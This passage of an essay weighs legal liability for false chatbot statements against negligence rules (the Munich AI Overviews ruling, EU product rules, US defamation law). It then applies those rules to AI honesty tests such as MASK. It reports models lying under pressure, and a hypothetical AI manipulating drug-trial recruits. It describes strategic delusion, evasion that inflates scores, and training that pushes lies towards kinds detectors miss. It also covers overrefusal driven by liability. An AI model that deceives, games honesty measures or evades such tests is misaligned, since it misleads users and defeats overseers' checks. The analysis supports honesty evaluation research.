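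The claim about profit goes back at least to *Powell v Fall* (1880), in which sparks from a traction engine, a steam-powered road vehicle, set fire to a haystack although the owner had not been careless. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the English judgment: "If the use of the machine is profitable, the owner ought to pay compensation". The judge, Bramwell, voted nine years later to clear the tramway directors in *Derry*. The two opinions are consistent because ordering the engine's owner to pay for the hay did not imply that he had been dishonest.

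Schneier and Sanders (2026) add, in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, that if software is cheaper than human writers, lawyers and doctors and also frees a company from liability for mistakes, the company will replace people with it even where it does the job worse.

State of mind is hard to prove for many false statements. It is less clear that a strict liability rule lets a court ignore everybody's state of mind, or that the company should bear the whole cost.

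### No-fault rules that already exist

Misrepresentation law already contains strict liability rules. Under section 552C of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a party to a sale, rental or exchange who misstates a material fact is liable even if the misstatement was neither fraudulent nor negligent. The other party can recover only the difference between the value of what they gave up and the value of what they received. Only some American states follow this rule.

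The fund's customer could argue that cashing in her investment was an exchange, in which she gave up $50,000 and received $48,000. The fund would probably reply that an investment with a 4% exit charge was never worth $50,000. She would also have to show that the fund made the statement for the purpose of inducing her to act, so the rule still requires some proof of state of mind. Purpose is easier to prove here than knowledge, because a company that offers customers a chatbot for questions about charges presumably wants them to act on the answers.

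Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 applies to the registration statement that a company files before it sells securities to the American public. If the document contains an untrue statement of a material fact, buyers can sue the company. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the US Supreme Court called the company's liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". Directors and underwriters can avoid liability by showing that they investigated reasonably, but the company cannot. If an AI system drafted the document and invented a large contract, investors would not have to prove that anyone knew the contract was invented. Most would not have to show that they had read the document either. The company could still reduce the damages by proving that its share price fell for some other reason.

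Section 11 is one of the strictest rules in securities law, but the speaker's belief still matters when the statement is an opinion. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a company had said it believed its contracts were lawful. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a sentence that begins "we believe" does state one fact, that the speaker holds the belief. If an AI system wrote that sentence and no director had considered the contracts, a court would have to ask whether anybody believed the contracts were lawful.

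Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The Commission must show that a statement was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it concerned something important to their decisions. It does not have to prove intent to deceive. However, only the Commission can enforce the section, and the defendant's state of mind matters when the Commission seeks money. To obtain civil penalties for a breach of its rules, it must show actual knowledge or circumstances that fairly imply knowledge. To obtain refunds after an administrative order, it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

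Each of these rules therefore has limits that fraud law lacks. Section 552C restricts damages, section 11 applies to one carefully prepared document, and section 5 leaves enforcement to a public agency. A general rule of strict liability for everything a chatbot says would have none of these limits.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), granted an interim injunction to two publishers who had complained about Google's AI Overviews. In January, someone had searched for the name of their online shop with the German word for "scam". The overviews began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, bills for services nobody had ordered, and a company that kept changing its name. Google's system had mixed in information about other businesses. One page it cited, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publishers.

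Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* explains that German law separates direct from indirect responsibility for an unlawful statement. A conventional search engine is only indirectly responsible for the pages it lists, and has to act once someone reports an obvious violation. LG München I held Google directly responsible for the overviews. They answered the question in their own words and structure, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

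Google relied on earlier rulings that search engines had no general duty to check, because people could not use the internet without search engines. The court replied that people could manage without AI summaries, since the links already make the internet usable, and that Google could compare a summary with the pages behind it. If Google were not responsible, the publishers might also have nobody to sue, because the websites had never made the false claims.

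Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that a speaker is not excused just because further research would expose the falsehood. It added that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

This reasoning did not depend on what anyone at Google believed. The court interpreted the overviews as an unbiased and sensible reader would, whatever the speaker intended. It considered the absence of a belief only when weighing Google's freedom of expression, and there it counted against Google. Some of the text expressed opinions, which German law protects strongly, but the court gave them less weight because an algorithm had produced them and they did not express anyone's conviction. A company that says its model believes nothing may therefore weaken its claim to free speech.

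The ruling leaves open whether Google is responsible the first time a falsehood appears. The court said a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, but it did not need to decide because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form. If later courts require a complaint, what the company has been told will matter in Germany much as it does in *Starbuck* and *Keene*.

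### Why an order to stop needs no fault

Because an injunction concerns the future, the court had to decide whether the false statements were unlawful and likely to recur, not whether anyone was to blame. An order to stop publishing something false does little harm to an innocent company. By the time of the ruling the overviews had changed, and some warned readers not to confuse the shop with a dubious company. The court still found a risk of repetition, because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty and nobody could be sure that the algorithms would not produce the same text again.

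Under section 823 of the German Civil Code, damages for past harm generally require intent or negligence. If the publishers sued for lost sales, they would have to show that Google had been at least negligent. Its failure to check the overviews after their complaints would help them. Fault would also matter if Google broke the injunction. The court can fine it up to €250,000 for each violation, but German courts do so only if the party was to blame for the breach. If the system generated the same accusation again, the dispute would be about how hard Google had tried to prevent it.

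The publishers won in interim proceedings, where a court can rely on sworn statements without a full trial. In June, Connor (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that the ruling was not final and that Google would appeal. Vetrugno describes rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that reached similar conclusions under different laws. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which could settle the question nationwide.

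### The EU's new product rules

A new Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed in the European Union from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used only for work, and the loss of private data. Under its preamble, purely financial loss should not trigger liability, so neither the fund's customer nor the shop owner who gave up her lease because of an invented court decision would recover anything. Only human beings can claim, and damage to reputation does not count, so it would not have helped the Munich publishers either.

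If a false answer leads to a physical injury, the claim may still fail because the preamble also says that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of the old directive in *VI v Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat aching joints with grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice for about three hours had a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that wrong advice does not make a printed newspaper a defective product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), an American court likewise refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia liable to readers who relied on it and fell ill.

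A chatbot that recommends applying horseradish for three hours has given wrong information, but it is also software that has malfunctioned. National courts will have to decide which description matters. The second seems to me a better reading of the directive, though only in a limited sense, because generating the answer is the chatbot's whole function, whereas the newspaper still worked as a physical object.

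Even then, the claimant has to show a defect. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Nobody is entitled to expect a chatbot that is never wrong, so if one recommends a dangerous dose in 1 of every 100,000 answers, a court has to decide whether that is too often. It would probably look at rival models and at what a better safeguard would have cost, as it would in a negligence case. American law has the same problem, and Ramakrishnan describes its product liability rules as a mixture of strict and negligence-like rules.

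The directive makes proof easier. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if a defect is likely but the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. But a manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so liability can still depend partly on what people could have known.

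### The case for strict liability, and for better negligence law

Gabriel Weil, who helped design one of the Rhode Island bills, would go further than the EU. He argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that negligence cases examine conduct too narrowly. If someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court would ask whether a developer had carried out the standard tests, but not whether it should have released a system that nobody fully understands. If a criminal got round the safeguards and used the model for a huge internet scam, the developer would probably owe the victims nothing, even if its engineers had expected the safeguards to fail.

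Weil would treat frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. American law holds people who do these things liable for the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, however careful they were. The comparison suits a model that helps someone build a weapon much better than one that misquotes a charge, since this branch of the law mainly concerns physical harm. Weil accepts that liability has limits, and that nobody could sue over the general spread of misinformation.

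In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) supports strict liability only for the immediate term. Choi starts from professionals such as doctors, whom courts judge by the customary practice of their profession. This lenient standard makes sense when the work requires judgement, some bad outcomes are unavoidable, and society cannot do without the service. AI development partly meets the first two conditions, but in Choi's view it was not yet essential, much like flying in the early twentieth century. Choi argues that as AI becomes part of ordinary life, courts should move to the professional standard where experts disagree about good practice, and to ordinary reasonable care where they agree.

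On this reasoning, the period of strict liability may be short. Schneier and Sanders put Google's traffic at more than 5 trillion searches a year, and a tool that summarises ordinary search results is hardly a fringe novelty. As the Munich court pointed out, AI summaries are not essential, but their place in ordinary search weakens the comparison with early aviation.

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks strict liability would be a mistake for general-purpose models because their developers would pay for all the harm the models cause but receive only part of the benefit. For example, a developer that must pay whenever a user misuses an answer about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine will train its model to refuse too often. The developer's interests are closer to the public's if it must pay only for unjustified answers.

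In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that governments should instead subsidise the beneficial kinds of AI development, in a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the decision about the medicine, because the developer would keep the subsidy and could still avoid liability by making the model refuse. Only a subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would work, and no government is likely to run one well. Weil's proposal does not solve this problem for medical advice, although the problem is much smaller for a fund's own charges.

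Ramakrishnan admits that the limits on negligence claims for purely financial loss leave a serious gap. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money by relying on an audit report that accountants had prepared carelessly, but could not recover it from them in negligence. Ramakrishnan imagines a stock trader whose parrot escapes and repeats tips about the market. Listeners who lose money on the tips cannot sue the trader. As the law stands, a developer whose AI sales agent defrauds people is in much the same position as the trader.

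Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to fill this gap:

- Developers would have a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things which would be intentional torts or crimes if a comparable human did them. For fraud, the victim would still have to show reasonable reliance.
- If a model had clearly malfunctioned, a jury could infer from this alone that the developer had been careless. The victim would not need an expert to identify the mistake in its development, although the jury could still find for the developer.

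The first change has some precedent. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed fraud victims to sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee who had defrauded them, even though their loss was purely financial.

For the fund's customer, this is the most useful of the three proposals, because it would give her a claim against a careless developer for her $2,000. It does not fully remove the mental-state question, because a court deciding whether a comparable human would have committed fraud must decide what that human would have known. The comparison has the same weakness here as it did with the invented citation. If the court assumes knowledge whenever a statement is false, the duty covers every hallucination on which someone reasonably relies, which is close to the general duty to prevent financial loss that Ramakrishnan rejects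 as too broad. Without that assumption, the court has to study the model after all. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's approach to negligence avoids this difficulty because it examines only what people did.

### False statements about people

American legislatures cannot adopt strict liability for everything a chatbot says. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), a lawyer sued over a magazine article that falsely called him a Leninist and implied that he had a criminal record. The Supreme Court held that a private person does not have to prove actual malice, but that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault. The judge in *Walters* refused to impose liability without fault.

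*Gertz* also barred punitive damages, and damages that a jury presumes without evidence of loss, unless the plaintiff proves actual malice. The Court relaxed this rule in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), which concerned a confidential credit report that wrongly said a builder had filed for bankruptcy. It allowed both kinds of damages without proof of actual malice because the report was not a matter of public concern. The Court did not clearly decide whether a state could drop the fault requirement altogether for such statements. A chatbot's answer to one user about a local builder looks more like that credit report than like a magazine article, so someone may well litigate that question.

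None of this protects the fund, because the US Constitution does not protect false or misleading commercial speech. That is why section 5 can impose strict liability for advertising. A state could therefore make a company strictly liable for false statements its chatbot makes about the company's prices, but a person whom the same chatbot falsely called a criminal would still have to prove fault.

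### What the customer must still prove

Even under strict liability, a court must examine the customer's state of mind if the claim requires reliance. It has to decide what she believed and what she would have done if the chatbot had told her the truth. If she needed the money for a house and would have withdrawn it anyway, the false answer caused her no loss. If she says she would have waited, the fund can challenge her account, and no one can test it by rerunning her decision with a different answer, as they could rerun the chatbot. Frederick Riehl doubted ChatGPT's answer in *Walters*, so he could not have recovered under section 552C even if the answer had concerned something he was buying.

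Even a finding of falsity can depend on who has the burden of proof. In Munich, Google had to prove that the most damaging allegations were true, and it could not. But the court considered the claim that a publisher worked with a debt-collection firm fairly harmless, so the publishers had to prove it was false. They had offered no evidence, and the court left that sentence out of the injunction.

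### One price for lies and mistakes

Under a strict rule, the fund owes $2,000 in all four variants of the running example. Critics can object that such a rule treats a lie and an honest mistake the same, when the distinction between them was central to *Derry*.

Supporters can reply that neither compensation nor deterrence depends on that difference. The customer needs the money whether or not the chatbot lied. As for deterrence, suppose the fund's chatbot causes $200,000 of losses a year, and software costing $5,000 would prevent 90% of them. A fund that buys the software has probably taken reasonable care, so under negligence it owes nothing for the remaining $20,000 a year.

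| Yearly amount | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the software | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Compensation the fund pays | $0 | $20,000 |
| Losses customers bear | $20,000 | $0 |

Under strict liability, the fund has a reason to look for improvements that no customer's lawyer would have thought of. If a second check cost $12,000 and stopped the remaining errors, the fund would buy it. If the chatbot's answers about charges saved only $15,000 a year in staff time, the fund would switch them off and link to the price list. Neither decision would depend on whether the model had beliefs. Schneier and Sanders accept that some AI products would disappear under such a rule and do not regard this as a loss.

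The reply is convincing for compensation. For deterrence it assumes that lies and mistakes come to light equally often. Suppose that customers discover 80% of honest mistakes but only 20% of lies, because a system that hides a charge may also hide the evidence. At $2,000 for each discovered falsehood, the fund expects to pay $1,600 for a mistake and $400 for a lie. To make it expect to pay the full $2,000, a court would have to divide the loss by the chance of discovery:

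damages = loss / probability of discovery

That gives $2,500 for the mistake and $10,000 for the lie. In principle, the court needs to know only how likely the falsehood was to escape notice, not what the model believed. But the best evidence of concealment would be that the chatbot gave auditors the true figure and customers the false one, which is also some of the best evidence that it was lying.

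Existing law deals with such cases through punitive damages, which usually depend on the defendant's state of mind. California, for example, requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have been involved in the misconduct or approved of it. A customer who had won her $2,000 without proving fault would have to identify such a person to win punitive damages as well.

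Weil wants courts to base punitive damages on the larger disaster that an incident shows could have happened. In Weil's example, an AI system that cannot honestly recruit enough people for a risky drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects. The developer would pay for their injuries and for the risk of a catastrophe too large for anyone to insure. Courts would not need to find a guilty manager, but the model's purpose would matter more. A system that deceives people to fill a trial is a warning about what a more capable system might do. If the system had instead misread the list of side effects, it might have injured just as many people, but the incident would be a warning about a different problem.

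The difference between fraud and mistake also affects a company's defences. A victim of fraud can generally recover even if she could have discovered the truth by checking, but if the misstatement was honest, her carelessness can reduce or defeat her claim. A company can often use its terms of use to limit its liability for honest errors, but it generally cannot exclude liability for its own fraud. A legislature that introduced strict liability would have to decide whether the fund could rely on a disclaimer in its terms that the chatbot may be wrong. If it could, the customer might again need to prove fraud.

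The fund would still want to know whether its chatbot had lied, because a new price list would not fix a model that had learned to hide charges. But the fund would have no duty to publish what it found. If 50 customers each received $2,000, the court records would show $100,000 in compensation but not whether the model had deceived them.

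## Choosing a mental-state rule for tests of AI honesty

A developer may want to find out whether its model lies before any customer loses money. It can put thousands of questions to the model, score the answers, and either publish the score or use it in training to make high-scoring answers more likely. Both uses require a rule for what counts as dishonest, and the law of misrepresentation is an obvious source. But a rule that works tolerably in court can do damage in training, because a verdict settles a dispute about one past statement, while a score used in training changes what the model tells everyone afterwards.

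### Borrowing a rule that mentions the mind

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey research on designing AI systems to comply with the law as if they were human, whether or not the law applies to them. They propose, for example, testing whether a system commits fraudulent misrepresentation when it writes advertisements. They concede that intent and mens rea, the guilty mind that most crimes require, do not apply straightforwardly to AI systems. This matters for their example because a false advertising claim may be an honest mistake rather than fraud.

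In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that a developer could drop the mental element of an offence when applying it to an AI agent. Their example is a Model Penal Code offence that covers false or misleading written statements made to obtain property, and that requires knowledge or recklessness about the falsity. The developer could instead require only that its agent never make such statements when trying to get someone's property. They think the public should care more about whether AI agents make harmful false statements in commerce than about whether the agents are culpable. They also offer a milder version, under which the agent commits the offence only if a reasonable person with the same information and cognitive abilities would have expected the harm. They would call this "deceptive business practice*", with the asterisk distinguishing it from the offence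 that applies to humans. They are not confident that either version is the best approach.

Without the mental element, the offence becomes one of strict liability. The milder version is close to negligence. An evaluator who wants to keep the mental element has to measure belief instead. That gives three scoring rules:

- the *falsehood rule* penalises every false statement;
- the *belief rule* penalises a statement that contradicts the belief the evaluator has elicited from the model;
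- the *care rule* penalises a false statement that a careful system would have avoided.

The rules score the chatbot's answer in the four variants of the running example as follows.

| Variant | Falsehood rule | Belief rule | Care rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the model represented the 4% charge | Penalty | Penalty, if the evaluator's questions bring out the 4% | Penalty |
| B: the answer depends on the wording | Penalty | Depends on which wording the evaluator treats as neutral | Penalty |
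| C: "definitely", on a nearly even split | Penalty | Usually none, for want of a settled belief | Penalty |
| D: the model read an old price list | Penalty | None | None for the model, but the fund is at fault |

### The case against testing for belief alone

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system honest if it states only what it believes, and truthful if it rarely states falsehoods. The paper proposes building standards around truthfulness, partly because an evaluator can then check a statement against the facts without a theory of what the system believes. The argument still holds up well, although GPT-3 was among the best language models when it was written.

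Their other reasons concern ways a test of belief could fail. A developer that wanted its system to lie freely could build one that nobody can interpret, perhaps one to which the idea of belief hardly applies. Training might produce such a system even if nobody wanted it, because a system that evades the test earns a higher reward. A large network of AI systems may also have no identifiable speaker. Evans and colleagues compare this to a company spokesperson who believes a statement that her colleagues know is false, much the same problem as in *Armstrong v Strain*.

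Their most interesting objection is "strategic delusion". Suppose that training gives the fund's chatbot 2 points when a customer withdraws and takes away 3 when its answer contradicts its belief. If it believes that the charge is 4%, answering "4%" puts the customer off and earns nothing, while answering "free" earns 2 − 3 = −1. If it believes that withdrawals are free, answering "free" earns 2 points. The chatbot therefore scores highest when it sincerely believes the false answer. A general tendency to believe convenient things would probably make a model worse at other tasks, but a false belief about one charge does not. A developer could also plant the belief deliberately, and in Variant D the fund has planted it accidentally with an old file.

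Evans and colleagues therefore propose a standard against negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where it was feasible for an AI system to recognise this. Whether a statement is negligent depends on the information the system had, what AI of the time could understand, and how much certainty the subject calls for, but not on why the system made the statement.

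They suggest two ways to decide what a system should have recognised. One is to compare its statement with what similar systems would say in the same position. Suppose a sales chatbot claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light when it blocks only one type. The claim is negligent if nearly every other sales chatbot would describe the hat more accurately or admit ignorance. This test fails if all the chatbots in a trade have the same reason to exaggerate. The other way is to have human evaluators and a panel of benchmark AI systems each rate the statement's accuracy from 0 to 1, and to call it negligent if both ratings fall below a threshold. For example, the threshold might be 0.3, and evaluators who know the facts might rate "withdrawals are free" at 0.02. Benchmark systems that have read the current price list might rate it at 0.03, which makes the statement negligent. If they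 have read only the old list, as in Variant D, they might rate it at 0.95, and the statement would not be negligent.

Evans and colleagues' proposal would not clear the fund. It would treat a developer or owner that should have supplied the missing information much as if it had deployed a system that "knowingly" made the false statement. The belief rule has no such provision, so a fund that never updates its documents would still have a chatbot that counts as honest. Critics thought *St. Amant* rewarded ignorance in the same way.

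The care rule differs from the milder version of the starred offence in how it treats weak models. O'Keefe and colleagues would judge an agent against a reasonable person with the agent's own abilities, so a weak model has an excuse. Evans and colleagues reject this standard because it would encourage unscrupulous companies to deploy systems that are weak or seem to be. Evans and colleagues are probably right where a company can choose its model.

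But a common standard can miss lies told by systems that are more capable than the benchmark systems. A chatbot might work out from three scattered clauses in a prospectus that a charge applies, then deny that it does. If the benchmark systems would have missed the charge, the denial was not negligent, although it was a lie. Detecting the lie would require measuring what the chatbot believed. Evans and colleagues accept that later standards might include tests of honesty, and they would treat a contradiction between a system's output and its belief as a warning sign even if the statement was not negligent.

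### How MASK elicits a belief

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a large test based on the belief rule. They argued that many supposed tests of honesty measure knowledge, so a model looks more honest as it learns more facts. MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) has 1,500 examples, 500 of them private. Each concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

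The test gives the model a *pressure prompt*, a realistic task in which a falsehood would help, such as writing a press statement. In fresh queries without that pressure, the model then answers three questions about the same fact, plus two indirect questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. A second AI model extracts the position taken in each response, and a program compares the positions. If the answers given without pressure show a consistent belief and the statement made under pressure contradicts it, the test records a lie. If the belief contradicts the facts, the test records an inaccuracy. A model that sincerely repeats a myth is honest but inaccurate, while one that misstates the poverty rate under pressure but otherwise gives it correctly is accurate but dishonest.

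In March 2025, the ten models in the paper's published ranking lied in 26.6% (Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (xAI's Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Those models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Scoring honesty and accuracy separately is still useful, in part because it offers some protection against strategic delusion. A model that passed the honesty test by adopting convenient beliefs would lose accuracy on the subjects where falsehoods are useful.

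MASK does not test for an intent to mislead. Ren and colleagues built that intent into the prompts by choosing situations in which a false answer could plausibly deceive somebody. As a check, they asked GPT-4o, outside the role the prompt had given it, whether its previous answer had been truthful. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of cases where it had not been evasive.

For the fund's chatbot, the result depends heavily on which questions the evaluator uses to elicit the belief. In Variant B, "Are withdrawals free?" contains no obvious pressure. If the evaluator includes it among the neutral questions, the chatbot's answers conflict, and MASK records "no belief" and no lie. If the evaluator instead treats it as the pressure prompt and elicits the belief with "What is the withdrawal fee?", MASK records a lie.

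Suppose that in Variant C each of the five belief questions independently has a 55% chance of producing "free" and a 45% chance of producing a fee. All five answers will be "free" about 5% of the time (0.55⁵), in which case the chatbot counts as honest, and all five will give a fee about 2% of the time (0.45⁵), in which case it counts as lying. In the other 93% of runs it counts as having no belief and escapes a penalty, even though it wrote "definitely". A belief rule could also compare the certainty a model expresses with a measure of its confidence, but MASK uses only the answer the model gives.

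In Variant D, the evaluator must leave the old price list in the conversation when asking the belief questions. Without the list, the chatbot might recall the current charge from its training and fail for contradicting a belief it did not have when it answered. Variant A exposes a weakness that MASK shares with Smolin and Wilder's method. If a chatbot consistently denies the charge, MASK will classify it as honest but misinformed.

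One of MASK's six categories avoids these difficulties. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), it places specific facts in the model's private instructions, encourages the model to tell the user something else, and asks no belief questions. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested the same shortcut for courts, treating a system as knowing what it has received. This is probably the best test available for a company's own prices, since the evaluator can put the current price list in the instructions and see whether the chatbot contradicts it.

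### Silence, hedging and padding

A chatbot that never answers never states a falsehood and never contradicts its beliefs, so it passes under all three rules. Evans and colleagues recognise this and say that developers must also aim for useful answers. The result of a test also depends on how the evaluator counts. If 10 of a chatbot's 100 claims are false, its error rate is 10%. If it adds 900 obvious truths about the history of investing, the rate falls to 1%, but the customer is no better informed.

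MASK's headline score, the share of examples without a lie, also counts evasive answers in a model's favor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples, so it scored 73.4%. But no model was openly honest in more than 46% of examples, so at least 27 points of that score came from evasive answers or the absence of a consistent belief. Ren and colleagues report these cases separately, so an evaluator who reads the full results will not be misled. But a developer that trained a model on the headline score alone could raise the score by teaching the model to evade questions.

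The falsehood rule creates the strongest pressure towards silence, because it penalises errors that care could not have prevented. An earlier draft of *Law-Following AI* (2025) is less strict about legal duties in general, and would let AI agents run some risk of breaking the law. The same tolerance makes sense in honesty tests. A chatbot that is 99% sure of a charge should state it, even though one such answer in a hundred will be wrong.

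The care rule reduces the pressure towards silence but encourages hedging, because a falsehood with enough qualifications is no longer negligent. Evans and colleagues expect users to discourage hedging by choosing systems that answer directly. That is plausible for general-purpose chatbots, but the fund's customer cannot change chatbots without changing funds. For questions about the company's own charges, an evaluator could count "please consult our terms" as a failure, since the company knows the answer.

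A different remedy is to ask follow-up questions, which Evans and colleagues call truthfulness amplification. An evaluator might ask, "Would I change my mind about withdrawing if I read the price list?" An evasive chatbot then has to reveal the problem, tell a plain falsehood that the evaluator can check, or refuse again, which is suspicious. Follow-up questions also help with misleading omissions, which MASK excludes by design and the care rule mostly doesn't cover.

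Penalties can also reflect how bad a falsehood is. Evans and colleagues suggest the formula

penalty = (1 − accuracy)ᵃ

where a higher value of *a* concentrates the penalty on the worst statements. With *a* set at 3, a half-truth with an accuracy of 0.5 costs 0.125, while a flat falsehood with an accuracy of 0 costs 1, as much as eight half-truths. A chatbot trained on this would have much more reason to drop the word "definitely" than to stop answering.

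### Proof for a test and proof for training

An evaluator can use evidence that would be too weak for a court. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 MASK examples by hand and found that the automated verdict agreed with theirs in 86.4% of cases. A court that got about one fraud verdict in seven wrong would be a scandal. But nobody pays damages over a single MASK example, and errors that affect all models equally mostly leave the ranking intact. With 1,500 examples, chance alone moves a lie rate of about 27% by only a point or so in either direction. The gap of 36 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 2 is therefore real, while the gap of 1.4 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B may be luck. (Errors that favour one model's style of writing are more serious, because a larger sample does not remove them.)

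Training needs better evidence than a one-off test does, because it can reinforce behaviour that exploits a measure's mistakes. Imagine that a chatbot could tell 100 equally common kinds of lie about charges, and the measure catches 95 of them. In a single test, it catches 95% of the lies. If the developer then penalises every lie the measure catches, while still rewarding the chatbot for withdrawals, the 95 kinds disappear and the other five become more common. The measure now catches none of the chatbot's lies, so the developer sees a perfect score. Real training is messier, but it has the same tendency. The loan model described earlier, for example, learned not to mention nationality but went on disfavouring the same applicants.

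False alarms also do harm. If a developer trained its chatbot on one of the probes that score obedience as honesty, the chatbot would learn to follow the fund's instructions, including an instruction never to mention charges.

Kolt and colleagues describe the same danger for tests of legal compliance. A developer that trains its systems to do well on such tests may inadvertently steer them towards violations that are harder to detect. Kolt and colleagues recommend adding adversarial testing in situations that the benchmark does not cover. MASK's 500 private examples can reveal that a model has memorised the public questions. But they elicit beliefs in the same way as the public questions, so they would not expose a model that had learned to answer neutral questions in line with its sales pitch.

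Developers should train on the care rule and keep measures of belief for testing. If a developer never trains against a probe or a set of belief questions, the model has had no direct incentive to defeat them, and a contradiction they uncover is still informative. The developer should then look for whatever in training encouraged the falsehood, such as a reward for withdrawals, rather than penalise the contradiction.

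This works for a fund's charges because the evaluator can look them up. It works less well when the model understands a subject better than the people and systems that check it, or when the question is about the model's own aims. The care rule then has no reliable facts to start from, so the evaluator can score only belief. Developers will be most tempted to train on measures of belief in these cases, where they are also least likely to notice that the measure has stopped working.
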